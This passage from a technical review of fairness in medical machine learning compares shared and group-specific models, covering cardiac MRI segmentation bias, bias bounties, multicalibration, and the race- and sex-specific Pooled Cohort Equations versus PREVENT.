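UK Biobank has about as many women as men, and the shared network scored 87% for both sexes. The gap appeared only for race, where the groups differed in size, so Puyol-Antón and colleagues attribute it to that imbalance. They also found that the gap was not explained by age, body size, heart volume, blood pressure or the other health measures they checked.

Unequal numbers matter only if the groups' scans differ in some way. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) matched 218 Black and 218 White people by age and sex and trained a classifier to tell their scans apart. It was right 96% of the time on whole scans and 91% with the heart blurred out, but only 55% on scans cropped to the heart, which is little better than guessing. The classifier relied mostly on the fat under the skin and on image artifacts, which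 are distortions from the scanning process.

The segmentation networks had learned the same clues. A simple logistic regression on their internal features correctly classified people as Black or White 95% of the time, even when the network had trained on only one of the two groups. This may be why balanced batches did so well. A flexible network that can distinguish the groups can learn a different rule for each, so there may be less need for separate networks, provided that training gives the small groups enough weight. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

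Training on cropped scans narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, then combined cropping with other remedies under an extreme imbalance of 15 Black and 4,221 White people. These are the median Dice scores on UK Biobank test scans:

| Training | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 84.6% |
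| Balanced batches | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Extra weight on Black people's errors | 89.1% | 83.1% |
| Two steps: find the heart, then outline it on a cropped scan | 95.9% | 93.7% |

Sampling the 15 people's scans more often nearly closed the gap. Weighting their errors more heavily, which seems similar, made their outlines worse. The two-step method did best for both groups without any rebalancing, and it does not use race.

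The results were different at St Thomas' Hospital in London. On scans from there, the ordinary network scored 88.6% for 30 White patients and 87.9% for 54 Black patients, a difference that chance could explain. Balanced batches slightly lowered both scores, while the two-step method with balanced batches raised them to 92.8% and 92.0%. A hospital therefore needs to check for a gap in its own scans before choosing a remedy. Puyol-Antón and colleagues tested their separate networks only on UK Biobank.

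### One network with several output layers

There is a design between one network and several. An image network has a feature extractor, which turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and an output layer, which turns those numbers into a score for each possible answer. Groups can share the extractor and have their own output layers:

$$s_g(x)=W_g\,f(x)+b_g$$

Images from every group train the extractor, but only images from group $g$ train the weights $W_g$ and $b_g$. A small group therefore needs enough data to train one layer instead of a whole network.

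Wang, Qinami and colleagues built an early version in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), drawing on the decoupling algorithm of Dwork and colleagues. Their main test used 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, with color and gray pictures as the two "groups". In the training data, 95% of the pictures were in color for five kinds of object, and 95% were gray for the other five. An ordinary network learned this pattern and tended to classify any color picture as one of the five kinds usually shown in color. They also tested the design on photographs of celebrities, where attributes such as smiling are more common for one gender. They scored this test by mean average precision, which is high when photographs with an attribute rank above those without it.

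| Design | Objects, accuracy | Celebrity photographs, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| One output layer | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Two output layers, using only the group's own | 88.9% | 73.8% |
| Two output layers, adding their scores | 92.0% | 76.3% |

Only the last version helped much. It adds both layers' scores for every image, so it applies the same rule to everyone without using group membership and is therefore not a decoupled classifier. Using the group's own layer, as decoupling requires, gained 0.4 points in one test and lost 0.9 in the other.

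The difference arose because the color layer had learned from only 250 color pictures of each object shown mostly in gray, compared with 4,750 of each object shown mostly in color. The gray layer had plenty of examples of the objects that the color layer lacked, so adding the scores helped fill that gap. The tests also favored adding the scores because they gave both groups equal weight for each object or attribute. A rule that ignores the link between group and answer could lose accuracy where that link is real and lasting.

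Newer designs let a network choose among several components. *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (2025) describes a shared network with several "expert" parts and a gate that accounts for group differences when choosing among them. On skin images, the network scored 0.841 on a version of Dice that penalizes gaps between groups. The same network with an ordinary gate scored 0.836, so the special gate contributed little to the score.

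### What full separation costs

Suppose a hospital wants a yes-or-no diagnosis from images for five groups. It uses ResNet-18, the network in the object test, which has about 11.2 million parameters (the numbers learned during training). The extractor produces 512 features, so an output layer with two answers has $512\times2+2=1{,}026$ parameters. Each parameter takes four bytes.

| Design | Parameters | Storage | Training runs |
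|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 11.2 million | 45 MB | 1 |
| Shared extractor, five output layers | 11.2 million + 4,104 | 45 MB | 1 |
| Five separate networks | 56 million | 224 MB | 5 |
| Five separate networks with a shared start | 56 million | 224 MB | 6 |

Four extra output layers add about 16 kilobytes, while four extra networks add 179 megabytes, which is still little for a hospital computer. The total size grows faster when a program averages several networks. Lee and colleagues used five networks for each segmentation model, so separate models for six racial groups would need 30 networks.

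Whether the separate heart networks take more training than the shared one depends on how an epoch is defined. The separate networks took 500 epochs on everybody and 500 for each of six groups, or 3,500 in all, compared with 1,000 for the shared network. If every epoch processes the same number of scans, the separate networks take 3.5 times as much training. If an epoch is one pass through a group's own scans, both approaches take the same amount, because the six groups together make up the full dataset.

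Separate output layers do not reduce the cost of testing, since either design gives five sets of predictions to check.

### When a network's features do not separate the groups

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* argues that it is hard for decoupled classifiers, including separate output layers, to help one group without harming another in medical imaging, because a network's features often do not separate neatly by sex, age or race. If men's and women's images have similar features that point to the same diagnosis, separate output layers only divide the data.

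The paper's alternative, FairSDE, changes the features. During training, a second component predicts the group from the features, and FairSDE adjusts the extractor to make this prediction easier. It also sets a central point for each combination of group and diagnosis, such as women with glaucoma, and moves each image toward the point for its combination and away from the others. Each group then gets its own output layer on these features.

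The table shows overall AUC, averaged over three runs. In the version of FairSDE shown, each group uses its own model or the ordinary shared network, whichever did better on validation data.

| Images | Groups | Shared network | Separate output layers | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Sex | 84.1% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Skin | Age | 84.1% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
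| Chest X-rays | Race | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Glaucoma | Sex | 81.6% | 84.4% | 82.3% |
| Glaucoma | Race | 82.6% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

FairSDE beat the shared network in all six comparisons, and in four more with photographs of faces. It gained up to 2.5 points on faces but less than one point on medical images. For glaucoma by race, the gain of 0.2 points is smaller than the typical variation between runs. The protection against harm also depends on the validation data resembling new patients. In one glaucoma run, the rule gave both sexes their own models, and one sex did 0.1 points worse than with the shared network.

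The glaucoma results don't fit the objection well. The researchers say that groups are hard to separate in those images, yet plain separate output layers did best there, beating FairSDE by two points. A hospital knows a patient's sex from the records, so it doesn't need to find it in the features. In theory, similar features across groups are even a reason to use separate models, as long as the same features mean different things in different groups. The researchers attribute the result to group size, which was nearly equal in the glaucoma data but not in the skin data.

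It is also unclear how much of FairSDE's gain comes from treating groups differently. Its extra training steps may produce better features for everyone. Putting one shared output layer on the new features would test this. If that layer did equally well, a hospital could get the improvement without asking for anyone's race or sex.

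## Adding and changing groups after deployment

A hospital that uses separate models will probably have to change its groups at some point. It might start treating adolescents, or find that its model for women works badly for women over 60. Zhu and colleagues, who found almost no difference between separate and shared classifiers on the biographies, write in an appendix that such changes are easy because the classifiers are independent, so a developer can add or modify a group without affecting the rest. They did not test this, since their experiments used the same two genders throughout.

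### What a new group changes

Adding a group doesn't require retraining the other groups' models if each model learns only from its own group's records. A hospital can add a model for adolescents without changing its men's and women's models, so every man and woman gets the same prediction as before. Retraining or removing one model also doesn't change the others. The same is true of separate output layers on a shared image network, as long as the developer doesn't retrain the shared part.

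The claim can fail if the developer chooses the models together, as DECOUPLE does with a joint loss. Take the earlier clinic with 100 men and 100 women, and suppose it has to flag equal shares of every group. It then adds 100 adolescents. These are the errors for each group:

| Share flagged | Men | Women | Adolescents | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 14 | 24 | 38 | 62 |
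| 50% | 16 | 26 | 16 | 42 | 58 |

Before the change, the clinic does best by flagging 30% of each group. Afterwards it does best by flagging 50%, and errors among women rise from 14 to 26, even though the women, their data and their candidate classifiers have not changed.

Transfer learning also links the groups. Suppose a model for 200 women also learns from 2,000 men at a weight of 0.1, so the men count as 200 people. If the developer adds 5,000 adolescents at the same weight, they count as 500 people and make up 56% of the total weight, so the women's model depends mostly on adolescents. The developer can keep the earlier model for women instead, but then women get no benefit from the new data.

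Adding a group gives the developer more to check, even if no existing model changes. With $m$ groups and $m$ models, there are $m$ tests of whether each group does at least as well as with the group-blind model, and $m(m-1)$ tests of whether it would do better with another group's model. The total is $m^2$, so going from six groups to seven raises it from 36 to 49. In six of the 13 new tests, the developer checks whether an old group would do better with the new model. If it would, the old group fails envy-freeness even though it hasn't lost any accuracy, and the developer can fix this by giving it the new model.

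The extra tests also make real losses harder to detect. If the developer runs McNemar tests and divides a 10% significance level among them, the level for each test falls from 0.28% to 0.20%.

### Splitting, merging and overlapping groups

Splitting women at age 60 replaces one model with two and leaves the men's model unchanged. If half the women are over 60, each new model has half the women's data, and its typical error due to chance rises by about 40%. Merging two groups replaces two models with one and reduces this error, but the developer should keep testing the two old groups separately, as Ustun and colleagues do when several groups share a model.

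Overlapping groups are harder to handle because separate models for women and for people over 60 can give a woman of 65 two different risk estimates. The developer can avoid this by training a model for every combination of attributes. With three yes-or-no attributes, such as being female, being over 60 and having a disability, this takes eight models.

But someone with an incomplete record fits none of the eight. If the hospital doesn't know whether a woman over 60 has a disability, it needs a model for all women over 60. To cover every possible gap in the records, it needs the following:

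| Attributes known | Models |
|---|---|
| All three | 8 |
| Two | 12 |
| One | 6 |
| None | 1 |
| Total | 27 |

Each attribute can be yes, no or unknown, so the total is $3^3$. Five attributes would take 243 models.

People also move between groups. If the groups are split at age 60, a woman's estimated risk can jump on her 60th birthday because a different model now scores her, even though her health is the same. A shared model with age as an input can avoid most such jumps.

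A hospital could also let the models for all of a person's groups vote. Tosh and Hsu prove that this works if each group has an available classifier that is perfect for it, but that it can fail otherwise. In their counterexample, with three groups and two classifiers, every such vote leaves at least one group with an error more than 25 percentage points higher than its best classifier's.

Another option is to rank the groups, so that a 65-year-old woman gets the over-60s' model if that group comes first. However, the developer can't always work out the right ranking from each group's size and each model's error in it. Tosh and Hsu describe two populations in which all these figures are the same, yet any ranking leaves some group at least 12.5 points worse off than necessary in one of them. The developer also has to measure how the models perform where the groups overlap.

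### Letting outsiders submit better models

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) gives a method for adding overlapping groups one at a time. The idea comes from bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. In a bias bounty, anyone can submit a group for which the current model does badly, together with a better model for that group. Requiring a better model excludes groups that nobody can predict well, such as blurry photographs.

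The group can be any rule that a computer can apply to a record, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. The method works as follows:

1. Test the submission on held-out data. Multiply the group's share of the population by the reduction in its error, which gives the reduction in overall error.
2. If this is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$, add a rule to the top of a list. The rule sends members of the group to the new model, and everybody else continues down the old list.
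3. Check whether any earlier group did better under an earlier version of the list. If returning the group to that version would reduce overall error by at least $\varepsilon$, add a rule that does so. This is called a repair.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more repairs are needed.

Suppose a population of 1,000 has the following numbers of errors under an original model, a model submitted for women and a model submitted for people over 60:

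| | People | Original model | Women's model | Over-60s' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 300 | 45 | – | – |
| Women under 60 | 300 | 90 | 45 | – |
| Men over 60 | 200 | 70 | – | 30 |
| Women over 60 | 200 | 60 | 20 | 50 |

The threshold is one percentage point, and the women's model arrives first. The error rates then change as follows:

| Version of the list | Everybody | Women | Over 60 |
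|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 30% | 32.5% |
| After adding the women's model | 18% | 13% | 22.5% |
| After adding the over-60s' model | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| After the repair | 14% | 13% | 12.5% |

The over-60s' model reduces overall error by one point, so it passes. But for women over 60 it replaces a more accurate model, and women's error rises from 13% to 19%. The repair sends all women back to the second version of the list. This also lowers the error for people over 60 as a group, because the men keep the over-60s' model while the women return to the women's model. If the submissions had arrived in the opposite order, the list would have reached the same error rates without a repair.

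### Why the updates must stop

Every new rule, including a repair, reduces overall error by at least $\varepsilon$. If the original error is $\ell_0$, then after $T$ updates it is at most $\ell_0-T\varepsilon$. Error cannot be negative, so

$$T\ \le\ \frac{\ell_0}{\varepsilon}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the list can have at most 26 updates, however many people take part. For the same reason, if the company pays bounties in proportion to the reduction in overall error, its total payments cannot exceed the price of removing all the original error.

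In practice, the company has to estimate each gain from held-out data. Globus-Harris and colleagues accept a submission if its measured gain is at least $3\varepsilon/4$, and they require enough data for the measurement to be within $\varepsilon/4$ of the true gain. Each accepted update therefore has a true gain of at least $\varepsilon/2$, so the limit becomes $2/\varepsilon$ updates.

The threshold is a serious problem for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, its error must fall from 100% to zero to reduce overall error by one point. The same threshold applies to repairs, so the guarantee allows a group's error to exceed its earlier best by $\varepsilon$ divided by the group's share of the population. Even with a threshold of 0.1 points, a group of 1% could lose ten points of accuracy without triggering a repair.

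Lowering the threshold requires much more data. For $U$ submissions and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the proof requires held-out data on

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{65}{\varepsilon^3}\,\ln\frac{2\,(U+8/\varepsilon^3)}{\delta}$$

people. With 1,000 submissions, $\delta=0.05$ and a threshold of one point, this is about 1.3 billion people. A million submissions would increase the figure by less than 1%. The number of submissions matters so little because participants learn only whether each one passed, and few can pass, so they find out little about the held-out data. The method can therefore handle a very long contest in theory, but no hospital has enough patients for the guarantee at a useful threshold.

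### Tests on census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method on US census data from four states, with between 21,918 and 196,966 people in each dataset. They began with a model that used a single yes-or-no test. Then they submitted a decision tree for each of 11 groups, six defined by race, two by sex and three by age. They trained each tree only on data from its own group.

Once a group was on the list, its error did not rise noticeably. This is weak evidence that the same would hold for new people, because the researchers measured error on the same data they used to accept updates and trigger repairs. Error could still rise for groups not yet on the list. In Oregon, for example, it rose considerably for Native people when the researchers added models for young and middle-aged people.

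The order of submissions can also affect a group's final accuracy, even when average accuracy hardly changes. On the New York employment data, the models for men and women passed in one order and failed in another. Overall error at the end differed by only 0.04 points between the two orders, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 points. The held-out data included about 4,800 Black people, so a difference this large is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

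The New York list also contains some evidence against fully separate models. For Native people, Black people and people of "some other race", the final repairs pointed to a version of the list that mixed several groups' models. For each of these groups, that version was more accurate than the tree trained only on that group's members.

These repairs complicate later maintenance. A repair points back to an earlier version of the whole list, which may contain several models. If the developer retrains or removes one of those models, predictions can change for every group whose repairs use it. It is easier to add a group safely with the list than with separate models, but the groups are less independent of each other.

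The method also only corrects errors that show up in the available data. If a hospital has never treated adolescents, nobody can show that a submission improves predictions for them until the hospital collects data on their outcomes. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest collecting better data on a group if its error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it.

### Two classroom contests

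In 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried a simplified version of the bounty, without the safeguards against overfitting. One of the most successful teams reduced overall error from 27.96% to 16.68% with 15 updates. The first two updates, separate models for men and women, reduced error to 16.98%, which was 97% of the total gain. Error fell by about 11 percentage points for both sexes, so a better shared model might have done nearly as well.

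The other 13 updates covered increasingly narrow groups, such as real estate agents and people over 30 who worked unpaid in a family business. The error rate for the unpaid workers fell from 22.6% to 14.5%, which would match a drop from 14 mistakes to 9 among 62 people. Without the safeguards, some of these small gains may be due to chance.

A larger contest in 2023 started from a much better model. In *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), 45 teams of students predicted incomes in the southern United States from data on 485,906 people. The teams made 6,914 submissions, and only 20 passed. Each team also built its own list from its submissions. The combined list's error was only about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's list. One team submitted only models for the whole population and still came fifth. So special models for groups may add very little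 when the starting model is good.

The repairs were still useful. Some late submissions were new models for everybody, and each triggered repairs because earlier models were better for certain groups. Replacing the old model without repairs would have lowered average error but made those groups worse off.

The contest also had practical problems. One team automated its search and made 3,137 submissions, which blocked the queue for everyone else. The organizers had to run strangers' code on their server, with some protection against malicious programs. The threshold was hard to set, because when the researchers replayed the contest, a lower threshold led to overfitting and a higher one to worse performance.

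Few companies have held bias bounties of any kind. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey of existing programmes, found five, all time-limited contests in the United States. Twitter's 2021 contest on its image-cropping software, for example, used written submissions and human judges. According to research described in the survey, companies that run their own bounties may have a conflict of interest, since they have little incentive to act on the findings.

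### How much data overlapping groups need

Tosh and Hsu independently developed a list method that works in the same way, but without the repairs and with groups fixed in advance. Its weakness is that the amount of data it needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proves that roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, even if there are too many groups and models to list, and that in general no method can do much better. At an $\varepsilon$ of one percentage point, the result reduces the data requirement by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

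Here $\varepsilon$ is again the group's extra error multiplied by its share of the population, so small groups still get a weaker guarantee. Some of the earlier methods that need less data randomize their predictions, so the same patient could get different results on different days. Okoroafor shows how to avoid this if a computer can put all possible records in order.

He also considers groups like the 27 in the example with three attributes. Each person with a complete record belongs to eight of them: the group of everybody, three groups defined by one attribute, three defined by two and one defined by all three. With ten attributes, each person belongs to 1,024 groups. The part of the data requirement that depends on this number grows only with its logarithm, so going from eight groups to 1,024 makes that part little more than three times as large. Computing time grows much faster. At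 an $\varepsilon$ of one point, the limit on the number of training runs rises from 1,600 to about 205,000.

Learning is faster if the available models include a perfect one for each group, as in the sharpest results of Bergam and colleagues and in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026). *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) studies when learning can be faster without such models. This is difficult because the best models for different groups typically disagree, but a person who belongs to several groups can get only one prediction.

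### Correcting one model for many groups

Multicalibration is an alternative for systems that predict risks. It requires one model to be calibrated within many groups, including overlapping ones, at every level of predicted risk. The usual method finds the group and risk band with the largest gap between predicted and observed risk, corrects those predictions and repeats. For example, if 40% of women over 60 with a predicted risk of 30% have the event, the method raises their predictions by about ten percentage points.

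That correction also changes the averages for all women and for everyone over 60, so the method may have to correct those groups next. Adding a group can therefore change other people's predictions, which Zhu and colleagues say separate classifiers avoid. But the method continues until every listed group is calibrated to within a chosen tolerance, so the old groups keep their guarantee.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the groups that the developer listed or that the method flagged.

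*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration that Meta uses in hundreds of models. It lists changing group definitions among the reasons companies have rarely used multicalibration, since laws and policies change and each new definition means more work. With MCGrad, the developer only has to supply the relevant features, such as age and country. The method then trains decision trees on these features and the model's current predictions to find where the predictions are too high or too low. After each round of corrections, it tests the model on separate data, and it stops when the corrections no longer help. If age is one of the features, the developer doesn't have to specify a new group when an age limit changes from 60 to 65.

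On 11 public datasets, this method reduced the largest calibration error for any group by an average of 56% compared with an uncorrected logistic regression. For groups defined in earlier work, the average reduction was 54%, compared with 51% for a competing method that received the list of groups in advance.

In live tests at Meta, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it reduced ECE for 86% of them, but ECE rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth. In a sample of the models that got worse, the researchers mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and testing on different populations.

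The results from Meta's own models are averages over all users and do not include calibration for individual protected groups. They show that a company can run this kind of correction at over a million predictions per second. The method was compared with a single correction for everybody, so the results don't show whether separate models would have done better.

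## American heart-risk equations split by race and sex

In 2013, two American medical societies began recommending separate risk models, called the Pooled Cohort Equations, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Doctors used them to estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years and to decide who should take preventive drugs. American cholesterol guidelines recommended the equations until March 2026, so separate models had a long test in routine use.

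### The four equations

The score in earlier American guidelines came from a study of white people only and did not cover strokes. Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2014) built the new equations in *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* by combining data from five long-running studies: ARIC, CARDIA, the Cardiovascular Health Study, and the original and offspring studies from Framingham, Massachusetts. Participants were 40 to 79 years old and had no history of heart attack or stroke.

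| Group | People | Heart attacks and strokes | Coefficients in the equation | Events per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 11,240 | 902 | 11 | 82 |
| White men | 9,098 | 1,259 | 10 | 126 |
| Black women | 2,641 | 290 | 10 | 29 |
| Black men | 1,647 | 238 | 7 | 34 |

Each equation uses age, total cholesterol, HDL ("good") cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. It multiplies these features $x$ by the group's own weights $w_g$ (after taking logarithms of age, cholesterol and blood pressure) and converts the result into a risk:

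$$\text{ten-year risk}=1-S_g^{\,\exp(w_g\cdot x\,-\,m_g)}$$

Here $m_g$ is the group's average score, and $S_g$ is the chance that a member with that score has no heart attack or stroke for ten years. $S_g$ is 0.9144 for white men and 0.8954 for Black men.

The 2013 guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a risk of at least 7.5%. The earlier threshold was a 20% risk of heart disease alone, according to *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort*. A 2017 guideline also used the equations to decide who should get blood pressure drugs. It recommended treatment at an upper reading of 130 or higher for people with a risk of at least 10%, and at 140 or higher for everyone else.

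### One patient, two risks

Goff and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old nonsmoker without diabetes, with total cholesterol of 213, HDL cholesterol of 50 and untreated blood pressure of 120. The risk is 2.1% for a white woman, 3.0% for a Black woman, 5.3% for a white man and 6.1% for a Black man.

With other values the order can reverse. Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, describe a 46-year-old man who smokes and has total cholesterol of 262, HDL cholesterol of 33 and untreated blood pressure of 108. If he is white, his score is 61.44, against an average of 61.18, and his risk is

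$$1-0.9144^{\exp(0.26)}=10.9\%.$$

If he is Black, his score is 19.08, against an average of 19.54, and his risk is

$$1-0.8954^{\exp(-0.46)}=6.7\%.$$

At a threshold of 7.5%, the guideline recommends a statin only if he is white. The published coefficients show where the difference comes from. The table starts with a 46-year-old with the cholesterol and blood pressure values from the guideline's example, then changes one factor at a time. The multipliers apply to the rate of heart attacks and strokes, but at low risks, multiplying the rate is almost the same as multiplying the risk.

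| | White man | Black man |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at 46 with the guideline's values | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Total cholesterol of 262 instead of 213 | × 1.41 | × 1.06 |
| HDL cholesterol of 33 instead of 50 | × 1.66 | × 1.14 |
| Blood pressure of 108 instead of 120 | × 0.83 | × 0.83 |
| Smoking | × 2.62 | × 1.73 |
| Final risk | 10.9% | 6.7% |

The Black man starts with nearly twice the white man's risk, but high cholesterol and smoking add much less to it. At age 70, smoking would multiply a white man's rate by only 1.23, but a Black man's still by 1.73. This is because the weights for smoking and both kinds of cholesterol change with age only in the white men's equation.

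The equations for white and Black men may differ because of the amount of data rather than biology. The 2013 group let a risk factor's weight change with age only if the change passed a statistical test, and the white men's data contained five times as many events as the Black men's. A real effect of age was therefore much easier to detect among white men, so the equations could differ even if the two groups were alike.

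Differences in the other direction can be even larger. Yadlowsky and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who smokes and has a blood pressure of 186 despite treatment. Her estimated risk is 6.3% if she is white and 26.7% if she is Black. At her age, a 10% higher blood pressure multiplies the event rate by 1.21 in the equation for white women and by 1.67 in the equation for Black women.

### Overestimation and the 2018 revision

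Critics soon reported that the equations predicted too many heart attacks and strokes. In early tests on three large groups of healthy people, the predictions were 75% to 150% too high. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, a study of patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, found that the equations overestimated risk in all four race and sex groups. Among the study's 1.1 million white men, 18.6% passed a threshold for statins under the 2013 equations but not under equations fitted to the veterans' data. The same was true of 13.6% of the Black men.

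Some of the original data came from the first Framingham study, whose participants were between 30 and 62 in 1948, and both treatment and smoking habits have changed since then. Yadlowsky and colleagues therefore dropped that study and added two newer ones, for a total of 26,689 people. They first fitted four equations to the new data using the 2013 method. Then they fitted two equations, one for men and one for women, with race as an input.

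The second version has separate equations for men and women, but each equation is shared across races and includes some interaction terms with race. For example, the men's formula in the Merck Manuals includes a term that multiplies race, age and blood pressure. The researchers also penalized large weights, which removes interactions that do little to improve predictions on held-out data.

The next table gives the slope of observed against predicted event rates among 5,333 people whom the researchers held out of the new fits. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 indicates overestimation.

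| Group | 2013 equations | Four equations, newer data | Two equations, newer data and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.73 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| White women | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| Black men | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| White men | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.10 |

The 2013 equations failed a calibration test for both Black groups and passed it for both white groups, although some of the test patients had been in the equations' training data. Refitting the four equations to newer data was not enough to solve the problem. The refitted equations predicted twice as many events as occurred among low-risk people, and too few among high-risk people. Only the two-equation version passed the test for all four groups.

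Yadlowsky and colleagues also calculated each person's risk twice, once as if Black and once as if white. Earlier research suggested that a Black person's risk should be 0.7 to 2.5 times that of a white person with the same risk factors. Under the 2013 equations, 33% of eligible Black adults, or 3.9 million people, had a ratio outside this range. For one in 29 Black adults, the choice of equation moved the estimate across the 7.5% threshold. This is evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't establish that any particular person's estimate was wrong, because the range is based on averages from other studies.

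The revision reduced these differences but did not remove them. The 46-year-old's risk becomes 6.4% if he is white and 4.3% if he is Black, a ratio of 67%, which is still just outside the range. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from sharing data between races, because the researchers also changed the penalty and the type of regression, and because calibration for later patients was much worse when they trained the new models only on studies that had enrolled people before 2000.

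About 11.8 million American adults would have dropped below the 7.5% threshold under the revision. For every person wrongly moved below it who later had an event, 13 people who had no event were correctly moved. Guidelines published in 2018 and 2019 still kept the original four equations.

### People who fit none of the four groups

Goff and colleagues had too little data to build equations for Hispanic, Asian or Native American people. They advised doctors to consider using the equations for white people with these patients, and rated this advice as expert opinion. They also warned that these equations would probably overestimate risk for Hispanic and Asian Americans, whose risk is generally lower than white Americans'. Native Americans' risk is generally higher, so the equations would tend to underestimate it.

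Later data confirmed the first of these concerns. MDedge's *Pooled cohort risk equations might overestimate CVD risk* describes a study of adults without diabetes in a large health system. The equations substantially overestimated five-year risk for Asian and Hispanic patients, but they did the same for Black and white patients, so the lack of separate equations for Asian and Hispanic patients was only part of the problem.

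A developer can in principle add a fifth equation without changing the other four, but the 2013 group required at least 12 years of follow-up, and few studies had followed enough people from other groups for that long. Researchers still use the substitute equation. For example, *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk is associated with AT(N)V neuroimaging biomarkers*, a study of brain aging, assigned its Hispanic participants to the "Other" equation and called this standard practice.

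A man with one Black and one white parent could reasonably choose either equation. If he had the 46-year-old's test results, his choice would determine whether the guideline recommended a statin.

### PREVENT: separate by sex, shared by race

*Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023) describes PREVENT, the new equations that the American Heart Association published that year. Women and men have separate equations, but race is not an input. The equations add kidney function, apply from age 30 instead of 40, and also predict heart failure and 30-year risk. A doctor can enter a patient's zip code to add the social deprivation index, a measure of local poverty.

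Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, used records of 3,281,919 people from 25 datasets and tested the equations on another 3.3 million. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, about 13% of the people in the development data were Black. That is over 400,000 people, roughly a hundred times the number of Black people in the data for the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations. A shortage of data is therefore now a weak argument against separate equations for Black patients, though it was a strong one in 2013.

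Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 patients in a Northern California health system. The table shows the results for heart attack and stroke. The C-statistic is a version of AUC for follow-up data, and a slope above 1 means the equations underestimate risk.

| Group | People | C-statistic | Slope (95% interval) |
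|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 81,424 | 0.80 | 0.86 (0.80–0.92) |
| Black | 12,134 | 0.76 | 1.21 (1.10–1.33) |
| Hispanic | 40,897 | 0.78 | 1.03 (0.96–1.10) |
| White | 193,337 | 0.76 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) |

PREVENT did better than the 2013 equations overall and in every group. Its predictions are still too low for Black patients and too high for Asian patients, as one would expect of a shared model. The study excluded about 340,000 people with missing test results, nearly half of those otherwise eligible, and these patients may differ from the rest.

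Adding race as an input might correct such errors, but "Asian" is a broad category. The slope was 1.01 for Asian Indian patients, 0.77 for Chinese patients and 0.71 for Filipino patients. Lowering the estimates for all Asian patients would improve them for Chinese and Filipino patients but make them too low for Asian Indian patients.

PREVENT's calibration differs among smaller groups and also depends on location, so even a correction for each group might not work elsewhere. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, predicted cases of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, exceeded observed cases by 29% for Chinese patients and 6% for Filipino patients. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) reports a comparison across health systems in which PREVENT had better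 overall calibration than the 2013 equations at Penn, but worse at Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai.

### Who moves to a different treatment category

PREVENT's estimates are much lower, so keeping the old thresholds would have taken many people out of treatment. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, applied both sets of equations to a national survey of 7,765 people. Among adults aged 40 to 79 without heart disease or stroke, 53% moved to a lower risk category and 0.4% to a higher one. The number of Americans taking statins or advised to take them would have fallen from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Diao and colleagues estimated that the loss of statin and blood pressure treatment could cause 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

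A second team estimated that 17.3 million fewer people would be eligible for statins, The Hospitalist reported. In that study, average estimated risk fell from 8% to 4.3% overall and from 10.9% to 5.1% for Black adults, according to Medical News Today. Diao and colleagues also found a larger effect on Black adults, 9.9% of whom would have lost statin eligibility, compared with 8.0% of white adults.

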